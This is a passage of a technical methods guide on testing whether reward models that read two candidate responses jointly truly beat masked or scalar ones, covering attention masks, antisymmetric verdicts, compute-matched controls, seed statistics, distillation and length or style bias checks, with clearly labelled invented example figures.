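If positions reset for each film and there is no mask, tokens from 25 different films share the same positions, and the network probably can't distinguish the films. Two responses might cause less confusion than 25 films, but the risk isn't worth taking.

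The joint version should therefore use ordinary positions, and the main masked version should use reset positions. To check whether the positions explain the gap, the developer can train a second masked version with ordinary positions. In the film experiment, the two masked versions scored almost the same, so nearly all of the joint version's lead came from attention between the candidates.

### Check the masked version against separate encoding

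Before any training, the developer should score a few hundred pairs with the masked version and compare each response's score with its score from a run on only the prompt and that response. Li (2026) ran a similar check in *Seeing the Options*, on a model that chooses which element of a web page to click, and found agreement up to 16-bit rounding. A second check is to replace the first response with unrelated text, which should not change the second response's score.

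Comparing scores is better than comparing rankings. When Bito and colleagues shuffled the films, their fully masked model should have produced identical rankings, but the agreement (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.988. The shortfall could come from rounding, which can swap two films with nearly equal scores, or from a small leak in the mask.

In some recent networks, an attention mask is not enough to keep the two responses separate. Li's base model, Qwen3.5-4B, combines ordinary attention with layers that keep a running summary of all earlier tokens, and that summary would carry information from the first response into the second. Li therefore processed the request once, saved the network's internal state, and processed each response from its own copy of that state.

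### Two-way encoders need a second copy of the prompt

In a two-way encoder such as PairRM's, information can also travel through the prompt. In one layer, the prompt's tokens attend to both responses. In the next, each response attends to the prompt's tokens and picks up information about the other response. There are two ways to close this path:

- **Mask the prompt.** The developer stops the prompt's tokens from attending to either response. This is simple, but it also changes how each response interacts with the prompt, so the result no longer matches ordinary separate encoding.
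- **Duplicate the prompt.** Each response gets its own copy, and the mask blocks all attention between the two halves. With reset positions, this matches separate encoding exactly. The joint version needs the duplicate as well, or the inputs would differ.

Another reason PairRM would need the duplicate is that Jiang and colleagues also use the prompt's marker in each score, and that marker has attended to both responses.

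Masking does not always reduce accuracy. *MICE* (2026) trained a separate document ranker for each of several masks between a search query and a document. Some of the masked rankers matched or beat the unmasked baselines, and one gained 5.5 points of nDCG@10 on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that this is because full attention picks up spurious correlations. A masked reward model could outperform an unmasked one for the same reason, so such a result isn't necessarily due to a bug.

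### Cross the mask with the output form

The mask tests joint reading for one output form. The developer fills all four cells of the earlier two-by-two table by training each version with both output forms and the same readout.

One way to do this borrows the formula of Zhang and colleagues. At the last token of each response, a linear layer produces two numbers, a and b. The preference score is then:

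- Difference of two scores: s = a₁ − a₂
- General output form: s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

If b starts at 1 and training can change it only in the general form, both forms start as the same model. When the first response is better, all four cells use the loss −log σ(s). Leaving a and b unscaled avoids an extra setting, β.

A verdict read from a final token after both responses would not work here, because it would bypass the mask.

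*When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the readout should be held fixed. It compares two models trained from Qwen3.5-2B that both read all the candidates together. One answered with a letter, and the other used a new layer to match each candidate against the question. On a test of choosing the right software function, the first scored 93.4% and the second 60.8%. This gap of more than 30 points is larger than any gain in the matched studies.

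### Make the joint verdict antisymmetric

The masked version is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the responses only reverses the sign of s, but the joint decoder isn't. The remedy is to run both orders and use only the numbers from second place, where a response can draw on the other:

s = a(y₁ after y₂) − a(y₂ after y₁)

Here a(y₁ after y₂) is the value of a at the end of y₁ when y₂ precedes it. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s. Under the mask with reset positions, a(y₁ after y₂) equals a(y₁), and the formula becomes that of an ordinary scalar reward model. In the general form, both a and b are taken from the response placed second.

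A joint model that gives a single number f for the pair can use the same idea:

s = ½ [f(y₁, y₂) − f(y₂, y₁)]

In the earlier example of conflicting verdicts (80% for A, then 60% for B), the f values are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their difference is 0.49, which gives A a 62% chance, close to the 60% from order averaging. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) proves that averaging the probabilities doesn't change the single score per item that best fits the verdicts. Order averaging therefore removes the order effect without favouring different items.

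The subtraction should be applied in training as well as testing, so that both orders contribute to one loss and the joint version gets the same number of updates as the masked one. Wang and Hegde put the chosen response first in every input. This is harmless under a mask, but a joint model trained on such inputs could learn that the first response is always better. Applying the subtraction in training prevents this.

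*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) penalizes the squared disagreement between the two orders. The penalty reduces the disagreement without eliminating it, and its strength has to be tuned, a step the masked version doesn't need.

### Give the masked version equal computation

Running both orders doubles the joint version's computation. For pairs as long as in the earlier example, the joint version processes 1,600 tokens per pair and the masked version processes 800.

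To equalize computation, the developer can train the masked version twice with different random seeds and average the two preference scores. Together, the two models process 1,600 tokens per pair, in both training and testing. This control is strict because separately trained networks make partly different errors, and averaging removes some of them. If the joint version is still more accurate, extra computation doesn't explain its lead. If it beats one masked model but only ties with the average of two, joint reading improves accuracy, but the same computation can improve it as much without joint reading.

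### Settle the choices before the test

With four cells, several test subsets and two versions of the control, a developer who chooses what to report after seeing the results can nearly always find a gain. A developer can also easily treat two models differently. In the web page experiment, Li chose the new model's checkpoint using one of the three test sets, but reported the joint baseline at its final weights. Li discloses this and marks the affected scores.

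The tuning budget, the number of seeds, the test subsets and the primary measure should all be in writing before training starts. A good primary measure is the gap between the joint and masked versions with the general output form, on pairs that differ in only a few tokens. The argument for joint reading predicts its largest benefit on such pairs, and with the general form the masked version can represent cycles too. The work then goes in this order:

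1. Check the mask on the untrained network.
2. Run a small control task that requires joint reading, described below.
3. Search the learning rate for each cell on validation pairs, with the same number of runs per cell.
4. Train every cell with several seeds at its best setting.
5. Run the test once.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The accuracies below are invented. Suppose each is averaged over five seeds and measured on 10,000 pairs of programs, where each pair has one correct program and one with a small bug.

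| | Difference of two scores | General output form |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Masked, two seeds averaged | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Joint | 83.0 | 83.4 |

Joint reading adds 3.0 points with the difference (83.0 − 80.0) and 1.4 points with the general form (83.4 − 82.0), an average of 2.2.

The general form adds 2.0 points to the masked version (82.0 − 80.0) and 0.4 points to the joint version (83.4 − 83.0), an average of 1.2 points.

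The interaction is how much one factor's effect changes when the other factor changes, here 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6 points. It is negative because the gains from the two changes partly overlap.

A paper that compared only an ordinary scalar model (80.0) with an unrestricted joint model (83.4) would report a gain of 3.4 points and might credit all of it to joint reading. When all four cells are compared, joint reading accounts for between 1.4 and 3.0 of those points, depending on whether the developer changes the output form first or last.

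The averaged seeds reduce that share further. The joint version leads them by 2.1 points with the difference and by 0.7 points with the general form.

How far to trust these figures depends on the seeds and the test pairs. With k seeds per cell and a standard deviation of s between seeds, a single gap, such as joint minus masked with the general form, has the standard error given earlier, s√(2/k). The other two are:

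- An effect averaged over both columns: s/√k
- The interaction: 2s/√k

With s at 0.5 and five seeds, the three standard errors are 0.32, 0.22 and 0.45 points. For one gap, the limited number of test pairs contributes a separate error of about 0.32 if the models disagree on 10% of pairs, and the two combine to about 0.45. The 1.4-point gap is then three standard errors from zero and hard to attribute to chance. The 0.7-point lead over the averaged seeds is only about one and a half standard errors from zero, so this experiment would not show that joint reading beats an equal amount of computation.

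The interaction needs the most data. To estimate it as precisely as the average effect of joint reading takes four times as many seeds.

### What other patterns would mean

The next table uses invented round numbers, with D for the difference of two scores and G for the general form.

| Masked, D | Masked, G | Joint, D | Joint, G | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 83 | 83 | Joint reading helps, whatever the output form. |
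| 80 | 83 | 83 | 83 | The gain comes from freer verdicts, which joint reading and the general form both allow. |
| 80 | 83 | 80 | 83 | The general form is easier to train, and joint reading adds nothing. |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Neither matters, and a published gain came from data, tuning or another confound. |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 83 | Training probably failed in the third cell. |
| 80 | 80 | 77 | 77 | Joint reading hurts, or the joint version trained badly. |

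The second row is the reason to run four cells instead of two. A developer with only the D columns would see joint reading add three points and would not know that the masked version can match that gain with a different formula. The third cell of the fifth row is suspicious because a joint model with two scores can express every verdict that the general form can.

How much a model can gain from verdicts that aren't limited to a difference of two scores depends on the labels. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) compared an antisymmetric pairwise model with a difference of two scores on synthetic data. The pairwise model was far more accurate when the preference depended strongly on the particular pair, and its lead narrowed as that dependence weakened. For programs with and without a bug, the label doesn't depend on the pairing, so the result in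 the second row would be surprising.

### A control task that requires joint reading

A joint version that scores no better than the masked one may have nothing to gain from the other response, or it may never have learned to use it. Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with the passage ranker in *Set-Encoder*. When they trained it on relevance first and then on avoiding repetition, it did no better than a ranker without attention between passages. When the first stage also included spotting duplicate passages, it scored higher than that ranker.

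| First training stage | Attention between passages | Novelty score, 2019 | Novelty score, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | No | 0.785 | 0.753 |
| Relevance | Yes | 0.779 | 0.743 |
| Relevance and duplicates | Yes | 0.821 | 0.803 |

The last model could also train for up to three times as many steps in its first stage, which is a confound. But a variant that passed information through a different token had the same first stage, and it failed to learn the duplicate task and scored only 0.773 and 0.748. So the extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement.

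Li and colleagues built control tasks for choosing among three or more candidates. In one, the model has to pick the tool with the median fee. With fees of 10, 20 and 30, the answer is 20. Replacing 30 with 5 changes the answer to 10, although the tools that cost 10 and 20 haven't changed. A model that scores each tool alone gives those two the same scores both times, so it can't be right both times. The models that read all the candidates in one input learned the task once the training data included examples of it.

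For two responses, rock-paper-scissors serves the same purpose. Each response is a sentence that names one of the three, the usual rules decide which is better, and the test contains complete cycles. The masked version with a difference of two scores can't exceed 66.7% accuracy, and the other three cells should all approach 100%. If the masked model exceeds its limit, the mask leaks. If the joint model with two scores stays near 66.7%, it isn't using the other response, and a null result on real preferences would be weak evidence about joint reading.

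### Other ways to get a misleading result

**Training only one version well.** When positions are reset and the masked version outputs the difference between two scores, it is an ordinary scalar reward model, so the earlier check against other developers' scores also works for it.

If a pair is too long and the software trims the end of the combined input, it removes text from whichever response comes second. The developer should cut each response to a fixed length before combining them, and report accuracy separately for the pairs this shortens.

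A base model may already have been trained to compare options. Chat models are trained on many prompts that list options and ask for the best, and Li and colleagues suspect that familiarity with multiple-choice formats helped their letter-answering model. Reading a and b from a new layer removes the advantage of answering with a familiar letter, but the joint version may still benefit from earlier training on side-by-side texts. That benefit is a real effect of joint reading on that checkpoint, though it may not carry over to others. Repeating the experiment from the raw pretrained network shows how much of the gain depends on that training.

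### Results from models that choose among options

Li's web page experiment comes closest to completing this control. A joint model that read the request and all the candidate images scored 12 to 17 points higher than one that encoded each image without the request or the other images. Letting each image attend to the request, but not to the other images, recovered 11 to 13 of those points, so most of the gain did not require comparing candidates.

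Li then retrained the joint model with the candidates masked from one another. Li trained only one masked model, which scored 1.1 and 0.4 points lower than a single joint run on two test sets, and 0.7 and 0.3 points lower than the average of five joint runs. Its answer token could still attend to every candidate, so these differences don't measure the effect of comparing candidates at that token.

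The film and book rankers gained more. Attention between candidates, together with ordinary positions, raised nDCG@10 by 0.02 to 0.05 in all four combinations of base model and dataset. Part of that gain could come from how Bito and colleagues padded the lists with items the user had never chosen. A model that processes the whole list together may distinguish this filler more easily.

Li and colleagues also trained a joint model and a separate model from the same base model, on the same data and with the same kind of output layer.

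| Test | Joint | Separate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool (choosing tools) | 82.7 | 73.4 | +9.2 |
| BFCL (choosing functions) | 58.1 | 69.9 | −11.9 |
| Mind2Web, 16 web page elements | 16.3 | 15.1 | +1.2 |
| Mind2Web, 64 web page elements | 13.1 | 11.1 | +2.0 |
| Open-Jev (mixed decisions) | 62.1 | 65.6 | −3.5 |
| JevBench (mixed decisions) | 73.6 | 71.6 | +1.9 |

The large loss on BFCL probably comes from a training or readout failure, since the joint model that answered with letters scored 83.6 there. Without that second joint model, a reader could easily have blamed the loss on joint reading.

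These tasks differ from judging two responses, and none of the figures can be used to predict what a masked reward model would score. But they show that the effect can be under one point when a cruder comparison suggests more than ten.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) studies a setting close to that of reward models. It uses a network to judge several solutions to a problem, and the network's layers combine full attention with attention restricted to one solution. Retraining the network with only the restricted attention would give a similar control with little extra effort.

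### What a small laboratory could run

The experiment doesn't need a large model. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained bidirectional encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters that read both responses together. Separate 400-million-parameter models for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on RewardBench. Pan notes that the comparison with scalar models isn't like for like, because Pan's models see both responses. A masked version would show how much seeing both matters. It would need a new readout, since Pan's models choose a response by filling in a missing word after both responses.

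A rough estimate of training time assumes 20,000 training pairs of the length used above, with five learning rates and five seeds for each cell, for 40 runs in all. The joint runs process 640 million tokens and the masked runs 320 million. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. On one GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, all 40 runs would take about 6 hours with 400 million parameters, 48 hours with three billion and 128 hours with eight billion. Real training could easily take two or three times as long. The equal-computation control reuses the masked runs, so it adds no training.

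Repeating the experiment at several sizes within one model family, such as Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, would test whether joint reading helps most when a model can partly do the task. If so, the gain should be small for models that can't do the task, larger for those in between, and small again for those that rarely make mistakes. If the gain disappears by 7 billion parameters, developers of large reward models have little reason to run the model a second time on each pair.

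Gains at different sizes are easier to compare as a share of errors removed. Going from 80% to 83% accuracy removes 15% of the errors, and going from 95% to 96% removes 20%, although the second gain looks smaller. A second model family is also worth testing, because the joint model's lead in the study by Yang and colleagues depended heavily on the base model.

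## Test what a trained joint model takes from the second response

Even if the masked experiment shows a real gain from joint reading, it doesn't show what the joint model takes from the second response. The model might find and check the point where the responses disagree, or it might only detect which response is longer. The tests below start from a trained joint model, and most need no further training.

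### Fit one score to each response

A joint model can give verdicts that no set of individual scores reproduces, but it may rarely do so. To find out how often it does, a developer takes a prompt with several responses, runs the joint model on every pair in both orders, and combines the two runs into one log-odds for each pair. A log-odds of 0 is a 50% probability, 1 is 73% and 2 is 88%. The developer then fits one score to each response so that the differences between scores match the log-odds as closely as possible.

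With every pair available, the least-squares solution is an average. For N responses, the score of response i is:

r_i = (sum of its log-odds against the others) / N

The table applies this to two joint models with invented log-odds for four responses.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| A over C | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
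| B over C | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| B over D | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In Model 1, A's score is (0.9 + 1.4 + 2.5) / 4 = 1.2. The other scores are 0.4 for B, −0.3 for C and −1.3 for D. The numbers are chosen so that Model 2 gives the same four scores.

For Model 1, the score differences are all within 0.1 of the log-odds and reproduce all six verdicts. The squared errors add up to 0.2% of the squared log-odds, so the model behaves like a scalar model on these responses. For Model 2, the squared errors add up to 36%, and the scores get one verdict wrong. Model 2 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scalar model can do.

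The test needs at least three responses per prompt, because two responses give only one log-odds, which can always be written as a difference of two scores. Four responses give six log-odds but only three independent score differences, so the fit must satisfy three independent constraints.

A good fit only rules out that the gain comes from verdicts a score can't express. Joint reading may still have helped, since seeing "408" beside "418" may have let the network catch the error, and its verdicts can still form a ranking. If the fit is poor, the next step is to compare the accuracy of the fitted scores and the original verdicts on labeled pairs. If the scores do as well, the part of the verdicts they miss doesn't improve accuracy. The scores may even do better, because each one averages several comparisons.

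Log-odds exaggerate differences between near-certain verdicts. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, although the verdict is the same. Liusie and colleagues describe two fits that use probabilities instead. One assumes the score difference is proportional to the probability minus one half. The other finds the scores whose Bradley–Terry probabilities best match the model's. The remaining error from either fit can serve as the test result.

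### How often model judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a small version of this test on prompted language models. With three responses, any two log-odds predict the third:

predicted s(A over B) = s(A over C) − s(B over C)

For Model 1 above, the prediction is 0.6 and the actual value 0.9. For Model 2, the prediction is −2.4 and the actual value 2.4. (The published formula for the predicted probability has the sign of the exponent reversed.)

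Xu and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaEval and responses from groups of three chat models, and had the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders. They counted the instructions on which no ranking of the three responses fit the judge's three verdicts.

| Judge | Three models far apart in quality | Three models close in quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21.4% | 20.9% |

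A judge that decided three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is not far below that. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences reversed when the responses swapped places, so most of its cycles probably reflect order effects. GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where order changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that it changes its criteria from one comparison to the next when responses are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason in writing first reduced order effects but increased the number of cycles.

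These rates limit what a joint model could gain from cycles. Reversing one of the three verdicts in a cycle turns it into a ranking, so a cycle rate of 8.5% affects about 3% of verdicts. Even if the judge was right each time, a scalar model could lose only about 3 points this way. A trained reward model may behave differently from these prompted judges, so its rate is worth measuring. *Who can we trust?* (2026) lists several other projects that found cycles in model judges and treat them as errors to remove, for example by combining verdicts.

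### Train a scalar student on the joint model's verdicts

Fitted scores are calculated from comparisons, so they don't show that a network could produce them from one response at a time. The developer can test this directly by training a scalar reward model as a student, with the joint model as its teacher. The teacher judges a set of new pairs, and the student, which starts from the same base model, learns to match the teacher's probabilities using the Bradley–Terry loss. The pairs should be new because the teacher may repeat the labels it learned on its own training pairs.

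A student can also improve because it trains on more pairs, or because a teacher's probabilities are less noisy than human labels. The control is a second student trained on the same pairs with the masked teacher's probabilities. Suppose the masked teacher scores 80% and the joint teacher 83%, and their students score 80.5% and 82.5%. The 3-point gap between the teachers then shrinks to 2 points between their students.

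If the student recovers the gain, joint reading helped with learning, but scores can express what the joint model learned. The developer can then use the student, which takes less compute to run. If the student falls short and scores fit the joint model's verdicts poorly, that suggests the verdicts don't reduce to scores. If the scores fit well, that suggests suitable scores exist but the student can't compute them from one response, although too little training would produce the same result.

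The closest evidence comes from document search. *Instruction Distillation Makes Large Language Models Efficient Zero-shot Rankers* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used one network, FLAN-T5-XL, as both teacher and student. Before this training, the network's nDCG@10 on one test set was 52.9 when it scored passages one at a time and 70.6 when it compared them in pairs. After training on its own pairwise rankings, its nDCG@10 was 71.9 when it scored passages one at a time, and it took 1.3 seconds per query instead of 112. The gain from 52.9 to 71.9 can't all be credited to pairwise reading, since any training on the task might have helped.

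Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) included the missing control in *Harnessing Pairwise Ranking Prompting Through Sample-Efficient Ranking Distillation*. They used a large model, PaLM 2-L, to judge passages both alone and in pairs, then trained separate student models on each set of judgements. The figures are the percentage of passage pairs ranked correctly, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | Passages judged alone | Passages judged in pairs |
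|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L (teacher) | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemma2-2B student | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma1-7B student | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma1-2B student | 74.3 | 85.5 |

All the students score one passage at a time, and those trained with the pairwise teacher do better. Two of them beat PaLM 2-L's separate judgements. The gaps between students are larger than the gap between the teachers, so the form of the training signal may have mattered, not just its accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run, and the test split contains only about 45 queries.

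Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, trained a scalar reward model to copy a joint encoder's attention patterns instead of its outputs. The encoder was small and had been trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. Zang then compared chat models trained with this reward model against chat models trained with an ordinary scalar one. Leaving out the attention between responses lowered the win rate by 2.4 points, while leaving out the attention within each response lowered it by 8.3. Most of the benefit therefore came from attention within each response, which doesn't require the other one. The encoder had no training on preferences, so this is weak evidence about what a scalar model could learn from a joint reward model.

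### Replace or hide the second response

For a model that gives two scores, such as PairRM, the developer can run the replacement test by keeping the first response, changing the second, and recording how much the first score changes. The choice of replacement determines what the test detects.

| Replacement for the second response | What a change in the first score suggests |
|---|---|
| A response of equal length to another prompt | The model uses the content of the second response. |
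| The same words in random order | It uses more than length and vocabulary. |
| The same response with new formatting or padding | It reacts to format or length. |
| An equally good response to the same prompt | It reacts to particular details as well as quality. |

When a model gives only a verdict, its log-odds should change with the opponent, because a worse opponent is easier to beat. We can test such a model by comparing two responses, A and B, against the same opponent, z. If the model acts as a scalar one, the difference in log-odds, s(A over z) − s(B over z), is the same for every z. In the earlier example, the difference for Model 1 is 0.8 when z is D and 0.6 when z is C, while for Model 2 it is 0.8 and −2.4.

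Without this step, it's easy to mistake an ordinary effect of the opponent for joint reading. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the choice of anchor (the fixed opponent) changed a judge's correlation with human judgements by 0.18 to 0.31. But an anchor that beats every response gives every model a win rate of zero, even if the judge is scalar and scores each response separately.

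The change also has to exceed the variation between identical runs of the model. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) has a useful design for this, although it tests a classification model. It measures how much an added option shifts the log-odds between two existing labels and compares the shift with that variation. Adding an option similar to the wrong label raised the log-odds of the right one by 0.10, enough to move an even chance to 52.5%.

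A reward model whose verdict is computed from fixed probabilities has little such noise, but a judge that samples its answer can have a lot. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The order of the responses varied between trials, so this figure mixes sampling noise with order effects. The responses in each pair were also close in quality, both averaging more than 9 out of 10 when scored alone. The study covers only 29 questions.

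Hiding the second response means applying the mask only at test time, to a model trained without it. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the model wasn't trained on masked inputs. Suppose accuracy falls from 83% to 65%, while the version trained with the mask reaches 82%. The joint model then depends heavily on the other response, yet joint reading adds only one point. No change in accuracy is more informative, because it means the trained model doesn't need attention between the responses and any benefit from joint reading arose during training.

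### Plot the gain against similarity

Jiang and colleagues' argument predicts that joint reading helps most when two responses are nearly the same. Controlled edits test this. The developer starts with a correct response and makes one change that introduces an error:

- one digit, such as 408 changed to 418
- one negation, such as "is safe" changed to "is not safe"
- one line of code, such as a loop that stops a step early.

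These are the most similar pairs. To make less similar ones, the developer rewords first a few sentences of the faulty response and then all of it, keeping the error the same. Changing the error as well would confound similarity with difficulty. The developer then plots the joint version's accuracy minus the masked version's against the share of words the two responses have in common.

A gain that rises with similarity supports the original argument. A gain that stays the same at every level of similarity suggests that joint reading helps in some way unrelated to finding small differences. If the gain is largest on the least similar pairs, the joint model may be using differences in style or length, which the closest pairs don't have. A low gain on the closest pairs is uninformative if the masked version already gets nearly all of them right, as Dong and colleagues' scalar model did on near-identical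 programs.

If the two versions disagree on 10% of pairs, detecting a 2-point difference between the gains at two levels of similarity takes about 3,900 pairs at each level, twice as many as detecting a single 2-point gain. The test should also include pairs that differ only by a harmless edit, such as "17 × 4" changed to "4 × 17". Neither response is better, so a joint model that strongly prefers one is reacting to something irrelevant.

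*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) shows how to produce such pairs in large numbers. One language model rewrote each response to switch it from meeting a criterion to failing it, or the reverse, while keeping style, length and topic the same. Another model had to confirm the change when shown the pair in both orders.

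A judge trained both to score single responses and to compare these pairs averaged a macro-F1 of 90.4 across six criteria when it later scored responses alone. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Training only on single responses gave 87.9, and training only on pairs gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Learning to compare close pairs can therefore improve a model that later scores responses one at a time, although some of the gain may come from the additional training data that the edited responses provided.

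### Joint reading can make biases easier to act on

A less welcome explanation for a gain is that a model that sees both responses can more easily use their relative length, format or position. A scalar model can also favour the longer response if its scores rise with length. But a joint model can treat a ten-word difference in length much like a 500-word one, and only a joint model can favour a response because of its position.

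Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared pairwise and pointwise judging with four prompted Llama and Qwen models. They recorded which of two responses each model preferred, rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the responses directly, and in about 9% when they scored each response alone from 1 to 7.

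In another test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions they were judged on, so a tie was the right verdict. The models declared a tie on 2% to 7% of pairs when they compared the two responses, and gave equal scores on 85% to 93% when they scored each response separately.

Part of this robustness may come from scores that hardly vary. A judge that gave every response a 7 would never flip, but it would also miss every real difference. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that many models gave every response the same score, and that separate scoring and comparison did not differ significantly in agreement with human labels. When models did vary their scores, separate scoring could be clearly better. In one test, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement was 0.353 when it scored responses separately and 0.245 when it compared them, where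 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, which avoids the problem of the constant score. They ran the same judges both ways on the 319 adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the worse response looks better, and on the 358 ordinary pairs in RewardBench's Chat category.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored alone | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
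|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Comparison made every judge more accurate on ordinary pairs but less accurate on deceptive ones. A bias toward attractive style could produce both results, because it favors the better response only when style goes with quality. The loss on deceptive pairs was smaller for stronger judges, and for GPT-4o it was six pairs, which could be chance.

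Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the worse response. The judge had often identified the flaw but given it too little weight. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2% when it assessed each response separately before comparing them.

Trained reward models may not share this weakness, since Dong and colleagues' joint model did slightly better than their scalar model on the same deceptive pairs. A developer should therefore test the trained model itself, splitting the test pairs by which response is longer. The accuracies below are invented.

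| Version | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 83 | 79 | 81 |
| Joint | 90 | 74 | 82 |

The joint version gains one point overall by relying more on length. If the better response were longer in 60% of pairs, the gain would grow to 2.2 points. If it were shorter in 60%, the joint version would fall 0.2 points behind. A gain from finding errors should appear in both columns. The same split works for formatting, such as which response has more headings or bullet points.

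### Human labels also come from comparisons

Some dependence on the other response may be correct, because people usually see both responses when they label a pair. A 200-word answer may seem thorough beside a 50-word answer but thin beside a 600-word one. If this comparison affects the label, a model that reads each response alone can't fully predict it.

The reply challenges an assumption behind the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues assume that a judge's bias about a response depends only on the prompt, the judge and that response. If the bias also depends on the other response, the value the judge perceives changes with each pairing, and a single score can't represent it.

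The argument applies to human preferences but not to labels with a checkable answer, such as whether a program has a bug. A joint model may use the second program to find a bug in the first, but if an irrelevant change to the second alters the verdict, the model has made a mistake.

Even when the labels are human preferences, a joint model can predict them better without judging the responses better. Jeong and colleagues cite 1970s psychological research in which people who compared options directly often focused on superficial features. A joint model could gain accuracy by learning to rely on those features too.

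One way to check is to have one group of people rate each response alone and another group compare the pairs. If the joint model's gain comes mostly from pairs where the comparison reverses the separate ratings, it has probably learned how people react to the contrast between responses. That helps predict which response people will choose when they see two side by side, but it is less useful for training a chat model because most users see only one response.
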